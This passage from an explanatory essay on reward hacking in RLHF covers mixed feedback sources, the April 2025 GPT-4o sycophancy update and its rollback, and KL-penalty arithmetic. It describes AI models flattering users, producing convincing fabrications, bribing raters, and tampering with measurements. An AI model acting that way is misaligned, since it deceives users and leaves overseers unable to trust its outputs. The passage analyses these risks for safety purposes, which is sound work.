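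Developers can challenge the premise about raters' errors by combining human ratings with automatic tests and criticism from other models, since a bad response would then have to score well with every source at once. Rewards could also come from measurements of the world, as Richard Sutton and a co-author have proposed. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* criticises that proposal for leaving open how to make the resulting agents safe. Any measurement is a proxy, and a powerful agent might find it easier to change the measurement than the thing it measures.

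Adding a source of feedback can also make the problem worse. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and it became strikingly flattering. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery.

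Developers can also limit optimisation, which challenges the assumption that someone will maximise the learned target hard enough to cause disaster. Under the solution given earlier for training with a penalty of weight β, a reward advantage of 1 multiplies the odds of a behaviour by e^(1/β). If a model produces a convincing fabrication one time in a thousand before training, it will do so 0.7% of the time after training with β at 0.5, but 96% of the time with β at 0.1. A behaviour that starts at one in a billion, such as attempting to bribe the rater, stays below one in ten thousand in both cases.

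Davis relies on this difference when he argues that flattery is a likelier result than threats or bribes. Wentworth answers that threats and bribes don't work very well on raters anyway, and that subtler tricks are more effective and are common in ordinary text. The penalty gives little protection against these subtler tricks. In Gao's experiments, it acted much like stopping training early, and choosing when to stop requires a better measure of quality than the ratings. One commenter on Davis's dialogue expected careful early stopping to keep performance from falling, but also to make it level off sooner. Competition gives developers a reason to keep training past the stopping point if the ratings are still improving.

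The remaining reply is that the damage would be reversible because people notice errors and correct them. OpenAI withdrew the flattering update within days. But its automated evaluations and user trials had looked good before release, and the company went ahead even though some expert testers felt the model seemed slightly off. Users noticed because the flattery was blatant. Wentworth expects the dangerous errors to look like good answers to everyone involved, so nobody starts to correct them. Yudkowsky adds that correction works only while the mistakes are survivable. Experiments with known answers, like Wen's, can reveal some hidden errors while models are still weak enough to study safely, but only on tasks where researchers can establish the truth without relying on the raters.
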